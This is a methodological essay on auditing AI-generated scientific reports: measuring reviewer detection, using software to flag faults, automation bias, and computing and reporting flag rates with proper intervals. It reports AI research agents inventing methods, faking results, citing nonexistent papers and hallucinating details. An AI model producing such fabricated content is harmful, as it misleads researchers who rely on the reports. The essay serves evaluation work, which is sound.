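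Evidence is mixed on which background makes a better reviewer. In another study in the Peer Review Congress abstracts, van Rooyen and colleagues found that reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote slightly better reviews, by a quarter of a standard deviation. But *Peer Review*, an overview of the subject, cites a later study in which no type of training or experience predicted review quality. Both studies judged reviews as a whole, so they don't show which reviewers find which faults.

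In the study of papers on breast cancer, three specialists answered the questions that needed knowledge of the field, and one trainee with a background in biostatistics answered those about statistics and basic facts. This division makes good use of people's skills, but with only one trainee there is no way to measure how reliable the statistical answers were.

Fatigue may matter too, though its effect on flagging is unclear. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites evidence that reviewers' performance declines over time, which is different from tiring during one session. In the CoDaS study, reviewers reached the flags last on the form and had to write a reason for each, so a tired reviewer could save effort by raising fewer.

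Kim and colleagues randomised the order of the biomarkers for each physician and recorded when each task began and ended, which made it possible to check the ratings for signs of fatigue. They don't report whether the later ratings were quicker or less consistent.

Shao suggested that polished writing could also make reviewers less careful, although direct evidence is lacking. In a related experiment, Emerson and colleagues gave each reviewer one of two versions of an invented paper, which differed in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found fewer errors in the positive version and scored its methods section higher, although the methods were identical. AI-generated reports that overclaim and leave out negative results may benefit from the same bias.

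### How an audit can measure its own errors

Training reviewers is unlikely to be enough. A review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, found that training may slightly improve the detection of errors. An audit should therefore measure how well its reviewers detect errors.

Researchers can measure how much experts miss by planting faults in some of the reports. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* suggests using test manuscripts to measure how accurately reviewers identify problems. For AI-generated reports, the planted faults should resemble those that AI systems produce. For example, researchers could replace a new method's score with the baseline's, delete a failed test, or cite a real paper that doesn't support the sentence. Some faults should be visible in the report and others only in the files, because reviewers may find one kind much more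 easily.

Someone has to check that each planted error is really an error. When *FLAWS* extended its test beyond machine learning, its checks kept only 7% of the errors that GPT-5 inserted and 32% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two experts then independently reviewed 24 of the remaining errors.

A handful of planted faults gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer finds six of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. Pooling results from several reviewers gives a more precise average, but their individual rates may differ widely.

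Measuring false flags in an audit also requires material known to be sound. Researchers could prepare two copies of a report, one with a planted fault and one with a verified version of the same passage, and give them to different reviewers. Any objection to the verified passage would be a false flag.

Human-written reports would make another useful comparison. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* paired 50 retracted trial reports with 50 unretracted ones from the same journals. Three scientists looked for discrepancies in all 100, reading them in random order without retraction marks. An AI audit could copy this design by pairing each AI-generated report with a human one on similar data and giving both the same layout.

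At least two people with relevant expertise should read each report and record their flags before they discuss it. They should note the exact passage and the reason for each flag, so that others can tell whether two flags concern the same fault. Publishing these original flags would let readers calculate agreement and estimate how many faults all the reviewers missed.

An adjudicator should then examine every flag with access to the code, data and logs, but without knowing which system wrote the report. Ordinary reviewers rarely have this evidence. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that they can't check the most important parts of an analysis without the data and code. The adjudicator can confirm a flag, reject it or leave it unresolved.

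A majority vote is a poor substitute for adjudication because it would have dismissed the valid objection that only one physician raised about the sleep question. Adjudicators also make mistakes, so a second adjudicator should recheck a random sample of verdicts, including those that rejected a flag.

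## Can software find the faults first and leave experts to confirm them?

Adjudicators can rule only on faults that someone has raised, and human readers miss most faults. Software can read every page and file, so some auditors use it to flag possible faults and ask people only to confirm or reject each one. The audit of 100 AI-written reports on gene-switching proteins worked this way.

Experts' verdicts on the flags show how many are right, but not how many faults the software missed. Suppose a report contains 20 faults, the software raises 12 flags, and experts confirm nine. Three-quarters of the flags are right, but the software has found only 45% of the faults. A more cautious program that raised four flags, all correct, would look better by the experts' verdicts but find only a fifth of the faults.

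### A quarter of the flags were wrong

In *YouRA*, Woo, Lee and Huang (2026) had people check possible faults that software had flagged in AI-written papers. YouRA is a research agent that records its hypotheses, results and failures in permanent files. YouRA and two other systems each wrote 30 papers on machine learning. Four language models from different companies then searched the papers for four kinds of fault, using the code, result files and logs. They raised 1,385 flags, about 15 per paper, and three people judged 270 of these.

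| Kind of fault | Flags checked | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented methods | 102 | 92 | 90.2% |
| Faked results | 85 | 64 | 75.3% |
| Mathematical errors | 21 | 15 | 71.4% |
| Nonexistent citations | 62 | 32 | 51.6% |
| All | 270 | 203 | 75.2% |

The overall figure depends on the mix of flags, and would be 82% without the citation flags. The figure for mathematical errors is rough, because 15 out of 21 is compatible with a true share of about 50% to 86%.

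A fourth person rejudged 90 of the flags and agreed with the original verdict on 69 (a kappa of 0.54). In 18 of the 21 disagreements, the fourth person was "stricter". Woo and colleagues don't define "stricter", but their figures fit best if it means rejecting flags that the original evaluators had confirmed. Working backwards from the kappa gives about 43 confirmed flags for the fourth person and about 58 for the original evaluators. The 75.2% may therefore be too high.

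Woo and colleagues multiplied the number of flags for each system by the share that people had confirmed, which gave 317 faults for YouRA, 298 for AI Scientist V2 and 429 for the third system, MLR-Agent. This removes false flags from the comparison but doesn't account for faults that the models missed. The ranking is sound only if the models missed about the same share of faults for every system. That share may have differed, because the researchers cut off the ends of code, results and logs that were too long for a model to read. Without the missing text, a model could overlook a contradiction or mistake a genuine result for an invented one.

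### Why citation flags fail so often

Woo and colleagues don't explain why people rejected nearly half of the citation flags. One likely reason is that the models apparently had no literature database for checking references, though they could compare a described method with the code. A model that relies on memory can easily mistake a recent or obscure paper for an invented one.

Invented references are also rare in most lists. Suppose one reference in 40 is invented, and a model flags nine in ten of the invented references but also one in 40 of the genuine ones. About half of its flags will be false, which is close to what the evaluators found. A database search could remove many of these false flags before anyone spends time on them.

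Other false flags come from careless reading. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI reviewers' criticisms of papers from Nature-family journals. Gemini 3.0 misquoted one paper and then objected to the misquotation. GPT-5.2 made a criticism that was correct according to a paper's main text, which gave a number as 281. Only by checking a supplementary figure could the expert see that the paper's real mistake was a typo, and that the number should have been 69,281.

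### A second check before people see the flags

In Paper Reconstruction Evaluation, the test in which agents rewrote 51 published papers, GPT-5.4 first labels the claims. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then rechecks each flagged contradiction against the original paper's text, code, figures and tables, and withdraws any flags it finds mistaken.

This second check may help explain why people confirmed 96% of the flags they examined, far more than in the YouRA study. But the task was also easier, because the software had the original paper as an answer key, and no such key exists for a new AI-generated report.

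The number of hallucinations depended heavily on the agent. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 averaged 3.0 per paper. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 10.4, but it covered more of the original paper's content. Most hallucinations were in the methods and experiments sections. In a test on 12 papers, giving Claude Code a summary of about 1,500 words instead of 460 cut its average from 9.8 to 2.3. The agent had probably been inventing details to fill gaps in the shorter summary.

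Miyai and colleagues argue that the share of correct flags is enough for comparing agents, since finding every hallucination by hand would take too much work. But this holds only if the software misses a similar share of each agent's errors. GPT-5.4 wrote Codex's best papers and also flagged claims in them. If it tends to label its own mistakes as supported, those mistakes never reach the second check, and Codex's average of 3.0 may be too low. The second check could have favoured Claude's papers in a similar way, but they still came out worse.

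### Certifying the sound numbers instead

Software can also certify what is right and leave the rest to people. *Beyond fabrication* describes a checker that does this for numbers, using fixed rules and no language model:

1. It finds every entry in the system's result files that rounds to the number in the paper.
2. It compares the words around the number with the labels on each matching entry and scores how well they overlap.
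3. It repeats both steps with ten slightly altered numbers. For 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
4. It certifies the number if its best score passes a set threshold and beats the scores of all ten altered numbers.

For example, one paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The checker certified this number because a result file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and no altered number scored as well. A number attributed to the wrong quantity will usually fail because the labels don't match.

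Human annotators judged 78 of the 85 certified numbers (92%) to be traceable. But the checker certified only about 23% of all the numbers. In a paper with 100 numbers, it would certify about 23, perhaps two of them wrongly, and leave 77 for people to check. Most of the uncertified numbers were traceable too (57% in one sample and 72% in another), so treating them as wrong would be a mistake more often than not. The checker often missed traceable numbers because a sentence contained several numbers, which weakened the match, or because a vaguely labelled entry scored higher than the correct one.

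The checker saves more work when an agent labels its results well. On average, the checker certified 76% of the numbers in papers by one OpenAI agent and 63% in those by another, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents.

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence that the human annotators had seen. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted only 7. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted and that the researchers hadn't used to tune their methods, 51 were traceable. *Beyond fabrication* recommends letting the checker certify what it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review.

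A language model is less dependable when it has to give the final verdict. The official judge for *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6-Astra, passed six of a sample of 30 submissions on research integrity. A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5 running in different software, used the same criteria and passed 12. Each judge nearly always gave the same verdict when regrading a submission, so rerunning one of them wouldn't have revealed the disagreement. The researchers didn't settle the disagreements by hand, so nobody knows which judge was more accurate.

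### Full papers and short passages

Language models may find more faults if they are given less text at once. The 2026 study of research on a virus and breast cancer, which compared experts' answers with those of four models, also tested whether the models found contradictions. A human evaluator had found 13 contradictions in the 24 papers. When the models were given full papers, two found one of the 13 and the other two found none.

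The researchers then gave the models only the passages, figures and tables that contained each contradiction. GPT-5 found 12 of the 13, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no results because of technical problems. The other three models all missed an inconsistency in one paper about which mouse models were used.

*Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* attributes the earlier failure to limits on how much text the models could process. That may be right, but the two tests also differed in other ways. In the first, each model had to answer a long questionnaire about the whole paper in one request. In the second, a person who already knew where the contradictions were had chosen the passages, which is a large part of finding contradictions. The researchers also don't mention including passages without contradictions,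 so we can't tell how often the models would have raised false alarms.

The human evaluator also missed contradictions. GPT-5 found five of them in the full papers and Gemini 2.5 Pro found three. Six more turned up in the short passages. But in the full papers, GPT-5 also reported two contradictions that didn't exist, and GPT-5 Nano reported four. The papers were written by humans. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

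These results favour asking software many narrow questions rather than asking it to find everything wrong with a report. The two halves of a contradiction can be far apart, so the software would have to compare statements across the whole report. It could collect every statement about the same thing, such as the number of participants, and compare those, or it could compare every passage with every other. Twenty passages make 190 pairs, which is manageable for software but tedious for a person. Even if only 2% of the pairs produced a false alarm, an expert would have about four to reject in each report.

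Experts would then have more time for questions that need wider knowledge, such as whether the sample was suitable or the analysis worth doing. The models in the virus study often did not comment on sample size and were less likely than the experts to point out possible errors or missing information.

### When the checkers share a blind spot

The models in that study also tended to leave out the same points. A checker that overlooks the same things as the report's writer is most likely to miss the faults that the writer left in.

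Combining different models helps to some extent. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that, of 100 errors planted in psychology papers, the best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Pooling their results probably also produces more false flags, which the study didn't count.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work and compared ways of using two AI reviews. Two reviews by the same model that had produced the work found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%, which still left more than 40% of the errors undetected. Two reviews by the different model did not find significantly fewer errors than this mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer and not from combining two.

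### Experts who follow the software

Human reviewers can correct the software's mistakes only if they are willing to disagree with it. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output over contrary evidence, could lead them to confirm false flags and to read unflagged passages less carefully.

The clearest evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

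*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with about 20 radiology residents, found a much stronger protective effect of training (odds ratio 0.09). The size of that effect is very uncertain because the study included so few residents.

No published study seems to have tested such deference among experts who check flags on research reports. The closest match may be an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. A flag should therefore come with the exact passage and the line of code or data that contradicts it. Experts may still defer to a wrong flag, however, even when it is clearly explained. *From model failure to system harm* cites a trial with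 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly lessen the effect.

The evaluators in the YouRA study rejected a quarter of the flags, but the fourth person's stricter verdicts suggest that they may still have accepted too many. An audit can measure this by mixing deliberately false flags with the real ones and counting how many of the false ones the experts confirm.

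Experts can also form their own opinion of a report before they see the software's findings. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that this reduces over-reliance on AI recommendations. But reading the whole report first uses up most of the time the software was supposed to save, so experts might do this for only a sample of reports.

### What the saving costs

Having software flag possible faults first could save experts a lot of time. If an expert needs ten minutes per flag, checking the 15 flags on a typical paper in the YouRA study takes two and a half hours. Repeating the data analyses in the Kosmos audit would take roughly 37 hours per report, though it can also reveal errors in the saved results.

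Checking only the most suspicious items saves even more time but misses more errors. *PremiseCheck* (2026) simulated this for factual errors in peer reviewers' comments. A person who read the three most suspicious comments on each paper would find an error for 40% of the papers whose reviews contained one.

An audit depends less on the software if experts also check some unflagged material. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated audits of a US food-assistance programme. When the AI caught every error it was assumed able to detect, 21 jurisdictions reached their target with AI-only review, and 27 did when staff also reviewed unflagged cases. When the AI caught fewer errors, these numbers fell to 17 and 25.

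Experts can also estimate how many faults the software missed by checking a random sample of the statements it did not flag. Suppose a report has 200 statements. The software flags 20, and experts confirm 15 as faults. They then check 50 of the 180 unflagged statements and find two faults, a rate of 4%. That suggests about seven faults among all 180, so the software found about 15 of 22, or 68%. With only two faults in the sample, however, the true number among the unflagged statements could be anywhere from two to about 25. The software may therefore have found anywhere from under 40% to nearly 90% of the faults, and the experts would have to check more unflagged statements to narrow that range.

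## How should a flag rate be calculated, reported and read?

Flags, whether raised by experts or software, should be reported per assessment so that readers can compare systems. Kim and colleagues report 51 flags in 55 assessments of the three rival systems and 3 flags in 21 assessments of CoDaS. The rivals therefore received 0.93 flags per assessment and CoDaS 0.14, a ratio of about 6.5. The ratio of the raw counts is 17, which overstates the difference because the three rivals together had more assessments. CoDaS still did much better, since it would have received 19 or 20 flags at the rivals' average rate.

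### Flags per assessment

| System | Flags | Assessments | Flags per assessment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDaS | 3 | 21 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.42 |
| AI co-scientist | 9 | 13 | 0.69 | 0.32 to 1.31 |
| Data Science Agent | 16 | 21 | 0.76 | 0.44 to 1.24 |
| Biomni | 26 | 21 | 1.24 | 0.81 to 1.81 |

The intervals treat the flags as a Poisson count, which assumes that they arise independently at a constant average rate. For CoDaS, which had three flags in 21 assessments, the lower limit is the rate at which three or more flags would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would. These limits correspond to averages of 0.62 and 8.77 flags per 21 assessments, or 0.03 and 0.42 per assessment. For any number of flags n above zero, a spreadsheet can calculate the two averages as CHISQ.INV(0.025, 2n)/2 and CHISQ.INV(0.975, 2n+2)/2.

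The intervals for CoDaS and AI co-scientist overlap slightly, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. If the two systems had the same true rate, a split as lopsided as 3 flags in 21 assessments against 9 in 13 would occur only about 2% of the time. The order of the three other systems is much less certain. Biomni received ten more flags than Data Science Agent in the same number of assessments, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 16% of the time.

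The rate for one type of fault is the number of flags of that type divided by the number of sessions. Kim and colleagues write that hallucination was the main concern for AI co-scientist, with "5 flags; 0.69 flags per session", but 0.69 is the rate for all nine of its flags (9 ÷ 13). The five hallucination flags alone give 0.38 (5 ÷ 13), with an interval from 0.12 to 0.90, which is close to Biomni's hallucination rate of 0.33 (7 ÷ 21). Comparing 0.69 with 0.33 would wrongly suggest that reviewers flagged AI co-scientist for hallucination twice as often as Biomni.

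A count of zero also needs an interval. CoDaS received no flags for biological contradictions in 21 assessments. If the true average were λ flags per assessment, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−21λ), which falls to 2.5% when λ is about 0.18. That is the upper limit of the interval, or roughly one biological flag in every six assessments. Biomni received two such flags, a rate of 0.10, and a system with that true rate would get none in 21 assessments about 14% of the time. AI co-scientist also had none, but in only 13 assessments, so its upper limit is higher, at 0.28.

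### When many experts read the same few reports

All these intervals are too narrow if, as seems likely, the 76 assessments covered only about 12 reports. The Poisson calculation counts every assessment as new evidence about the system, but another reader of the same report could add a flag without adding information about how often the system goes wrong.

Survey statisticians correct for this with a "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of readers per report and r is the correlation between the flag counts of two people who read the same report. Dividing the number of assessments by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent assessments.

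If CoDaS, Data Science Agent and Biomni each had three reports, each report would have had about seven readers. Kim and colleagues don't publish r for the flags. If r were 0.5, the design effect would be 4, and Biomni's 21 assessments would be equivalent to about five independent ones. Biomni's interval would then widen from 0.81–1.81 to roughly 0.5–2.6.

When the same people read several systems' reports, comparing the systems within each session removes much of the effect of reviewers' strictness, because a strict reviewer flags more in all of the reports. But this comparison requires the flag counts for each session, and Kim and colleagues published only the totals.

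An audit can stop popular complaints from inflating the rate by counting faults instead of flags:

1. Record which report and passage each flag concerns.
2. Merge flags that make the same objection to the same passage.
3. Remove the flags that an adjudicator rejects.
4. Divide the number of remaining faults by the number of reports.

If nine readers of one Biomni report all objected to its AUC of 0.517, the second step would turn nine flags into one fault.

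This count is also biased, because more readers find more faults. If each reader has a 20% chance of noticing a particular fault, four readers have a 59% chance of finding it and nine have an 87% chance. A report with four readers could therefore look cleaner than one with nine even if both had the same number of faults. A fair comparison uses the same number of readers for each report, picked at random from those reports that had more.

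The interval should come from resampling whole reports, a method called the cluster bootstrap. A program randomly draws as many reports as the audit contained, allowing repeats, and keeps all the data from each one. It calculates the rate, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Suppose that Biomni's 26 flags consisted of 18 from the nine readers of one report, 7 from the eight readers of another and 1 from the four readers of a third. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three reports with replacement. One consists of the first report three times, for a rate of 2.0 flags per reader, and another consists of the third report three times, for a rate of 0.25. Each has a probability of 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% cut off at either end, so the interval runs from 0.25 to 2.0. This interval is probably still too narrow, because resampling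 can't produce a report that is better than the best or worse than the worst of the three in the sample.

The real remedy is to assess more reports. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write expert reports, collected two independent expert ratings for each of 45 reports. The CoDaS study could likewise have spread its 76 assessments over 38 reports, with two for each. If the correlation between ratings of the same report were 0.5, those assessments would have been worth about 51 independent ones instead of 21. The extra reports would have been cheap, since Kim and colleagues estimate that a CoDaS run costs $3.91 in model fees.

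### Rates per claim

Because experts in the Kosmos audit judged every sampled statement, its results give rates per claim, and these need intervals too.

| Origin of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

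These are Wilson intervals, which suit shares because they never go below 0% or above 100%. Each interval contains every possible true share that would put the observed share within 1.96 standard errors of it. In a larger audit, experts might support as few as a third of Kosmos's interpretations or as many as three-quarters. The 102 statements came from only three reports, so these intervals are probably too narrow.

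Mitchener and colleagues write that an average Kosmos report contains three or four discovery narratives with 25 claims each. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of a narrative's 25 claims would be wrong. If errors were independent, the chance of a narrative having no errors would be 0.794²⁵, or 0.3%. Even at 86% accuracy, the top of the interval, the chance would be only about 2%. Accuracy would have to be 97% for a narrative to have an even chance of containing no errors.

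Errors are probably not independent, because the 25 claims rest on only eight or nine separate analyses and literature searches, and one bad analysis can make several claims wrong. In the extreme case where all the claims from one analysis or search were right or wrong together, the chance of a narrative with no wrong claims would rise to between 13% and 16%. The average would still be five wrong claims per narrative, but the errors would be concentrated in fewer narratives.

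The right denominator depends on what the reader wants to know:

| Rate | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flags ÷ assessments | How often does a reader object? | Counts a fault again for every reader who notices it |
| Distinct faults ÷ reports | How many known faults does a typical report have? | Rises with the number of readers |
| Reports with a serious fault ÷ reports | How often is a report unsafe to rely on? | Needs many reports |
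| Refuted claims ÷ claims judged | How likely is a claim to be wrong? | Depends on the mix of claims and leaves out omissions |
| Confirmed flags ÷ flags checked | How often is a flag right? | Leaves out the faults that nobody flagged |

### From flags back to faults

All these rates depend on what the reviewers noticed. On average:

**flags = faults × detection rate + false flags**

A worse system can therefore receive fewer flags:

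| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 8 | 15 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 20% |
| Faults found | 4 | 3 |
| False flags | 1 | 1 |
| Total flags | 5 | 4 |

This could happen if report A printed its bad results, such as an AUC below 0.5, while most of the faults in report B were numbers from the wrong run, which a reader could detect only by checking the system's files. Developers who use flags to improve a system could cause this by accident if they fix only the faults reviewers notice, because the remaining faults will be the hardest to see.

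Differences in detection are unlikely to explain the whole gap between CoDaS and Biomni. If the two systems' reports had equally many faults and reviewers raised no false flags, reviewers would have had to detect Biomni's faults nearly nine times as often as CoDaS's (26 ÷ 3). That is possible only if most of CoDaS's faults were hard to detect. If reviewers detected Biomni's faults three times as often, Biomni's reports would still have had about three times as many faults as CoDaS's.

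Subtracting the false flags from the total and dividing by the detection rate gives a rough estimate of the number of faults. The reviewers in the BMJ experiment found about 30% of the planted errors. At that rate, and with no false flags, CoDaS's 0.14 flags per assessment would imply about half a fault per report. At a detection rate of 10%, it would imply 1.4 faults. Neither estimate is reliable without a detection rate measured on similar reports.

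False flags can distort a count just as badly. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of how severe language models' errors are, compared a pair of AI judges with one human expert on 100 responses. At one severity threshold, the judges caught every response that the expert considered severe, but only 18% of their flags were correct. These figures fit two severe responses and 11 flags, nine of them false, so the perfect detection rate is based on only two responses. Counting the flags would overestimate the number of severe errors more than fivefold.

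The judges in *ERRORQUAKE* overrated the severity of errors for every model, and the paper concludes from this that the ranking of models is unaffected. But the rate of overrating ranged from 15% for one model to 55% for another, which could easily reverse the order of two models with similar error rates.

### Length, type of output and severity

A longer report can contain more faults, so a rate per report favours short ones. In a logged run on the large depression dataset, Data Science Agent's language model produced only 1,400 tokens of text, or roughly 1,000 words. If CoDaS's reports were several times longer, as seems likely, a rate per 1,000 words would increase CoDaS's lead.

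A system could halve its flag rate per 1,000 words by doubling the length of its reports with background material that draws no flags. Reviewers may also read a long report less carefully and miss more faults. The number of checkable claims is a better denominator than the word count. Some faults have a natural denominator of their own, so invented references, for example, can be reported per 100 references.

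The overall rate also depends on the mix of claims in a report. At Kosmos's rates, a report with 80% data-analysis statements and 20% interpretations would score about 80%, and one with the reverse mix would score about 63%, although the system would be equally reliable at each task in both cases. Auditors can report a separate rate for each type of claim, or weight every system's rates by the same mix.

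Neither method works well for AI co-scientist, because a suggestion that two things might be related is hard to prove wrong. A system that only makes such suggestions could have a very low error rate and still be of little use.

Severity is harder to adjust for. Some auditors might give serious faults extra weight, but the choice of weight can decide which report scores worse. Suppose one report has a single serious fault and another has four minor ones. The first scores worse if a serious fault counts as five minor ones, but the second scores worse if it counts as only three. Auditors can avoid this problem by counting serious and minor faults separately.

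The most useful figure for someone deciding whether to rely on a system may be the share of reports with at least one fault that overturns the main conclusion. If CoDaS's developers judged their three flags correctly, reviewers found no such fault in its reports. But finding none in three reports is compatible with a true share of up to 71%. To bring that limit below 5%, an audit would need to find no such fault in about 72 reports, with reviewers good enough not to miss one.

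### Claims that nobody could check

In their audit of XCIENTIST and three other research systems, Wang and colleagues counted unverifiable claims together with mismatches. On one task, InternAgent-1.5 made 16 claims that required its code to match the method it described. The auditors could neither confirm nor refute any of them, so the system's rate was 100% even though no mismatch had been proven.

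Combining the two can also reverse a ranking. These are the results for claims about experiments in a traffic-forecasting task:

| System | Claims | Mismatched | Unverifiable | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternAgent-1.5 | 21 | 0 | 8 | 38% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 18 | 2 | 1 | 17% |

InternAgent-1.5 looks twice as bad, but only AI-Scientist-v2 had confirmed mismatches. Wang and colleagues themselves warn readers to look at the two counts separately.

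A range is more informative than a combined rate. The lower end counts only confirmed mismatches, and the upper end adds every unverifiable claim.

| | First check | After the wider search |
|---|---|---|
| Three comparison systems | 4% to 54% | 14% to 21% |
| XCIENTIST | 0.8% to 8% | 1.1% to 1.9% |

The width of each range shows how much the auditors couldn't settle. For the comparison systems, the first range was so wide that it hardly narrowed down the true rate. The wider search more than tripled the lower end, so counting only the mismatches confirmed in the first check would also have been badly misleading.

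Dropping the unverifiable claims from the calculation doesn't solve the problem either, because it assumes they are as reliable as the others, and the wider search found they were less so. Readers can't calculate such a range for the Kosmos audit, which published no "unsure" verdicts.

### A reporting checklist

Readers can make these corrections only if a study reports enough detail, and most studies don't. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined 284 language-technology conference papers in which people had judged long AI-written texts. They checked each paper for 20 details, such as the number of judges and their instructions. The median paper reported seven, and no paper reported them all. Only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals or significance tests, and none calculated in advance how large a sample it needed.

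Reporting is probably worse than Mei and colleagues found, because they gave credit for any mention of a detail, however vague. They also include a model paragraph describing their own study, to show that good reporting takes little space. That paragraph gives agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, but their methods section gives it as 81%.

*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies and found that 56% didn't report whether the evaluation was blinded. Its QUEST framework recommends at least 130 outputs and six evaluators for decisions about patients. For medical education, it recommends 100 outputs and four evaluators.

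Tam and colleagues based these sample sizes on the larger of the studies they reviewed, not on how precise the results need to be. If about 20% of claims are wrong, a random sample of 100 claims estimates the error rate to within about 8 percentage points, and 130 claims to within 7. Getting within 5 points takes about 250 claims, and more if many of them come from the same report.

QUEST also asks evaluators to discuss their disagreements, revise the guidelines and repeat the evaluation until they agree well, for example with a kappa of at least 0.7. This helps clarify the rules, but agreement after discussion will usually be higher than agreement between experts working alone. An audit should therefore also publish the first-round agreement.

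Two years after QUEST, Yang et al. (2026) reviewed evaluations of health-care language models and still found them insufficiently standardised. They call for frameworks that define the indicators, the criteria for judging them, the guidance for evaluators and the procedure. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds the question of how a study classifies malformed or partial outputs. If a report has an empty results table, auditors could count one fault, count every missing result or exclude the report, and each choice gives a different rate.

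The checklist below combines this guidance with the problems described above and compares it with what Kim and colleagues published about their flags.

| What to report | The CoDaS study |
|---|---|
| Number of different reports, and how the auditors chose them | Not stated, but probably 12 reports |
| Length of the reports and number of checkable claims | Not given with the flags |
| Readers per report and reports per reader | Only the number of sessions per dataset |
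| Reviewers' number, expertise, training and ties to the developers | Number, fields and experience |
| What reviewers could see, including code, data, logs and system names | Names hidden, no mention of code or logs |
| Definition of each fault, and whether a flag means one fault or a ticked category | Categories named, unit unclear |
| Rules for unverifiable claims and for empty or broken output | None given |
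| Flags that an independent adjudicator confirmed, rejected or left unresolved | Developers inspected only the CoDaS flags |
| Distinct faults, by type and by effect on the main conclusion | Flags by type |
| Numerator, denominator and 95% interval for every rate, allowing for repeated readings | Counts, and one rate printed beside the wrong count |
| Agreement on flags before any discussion | Agreement on quality scores only |
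| Detection rate and false-flag rate | Not measured |
| Results for human-written reports under the same conditions | None |
| The written reason for every flag | Ten comments quoted |
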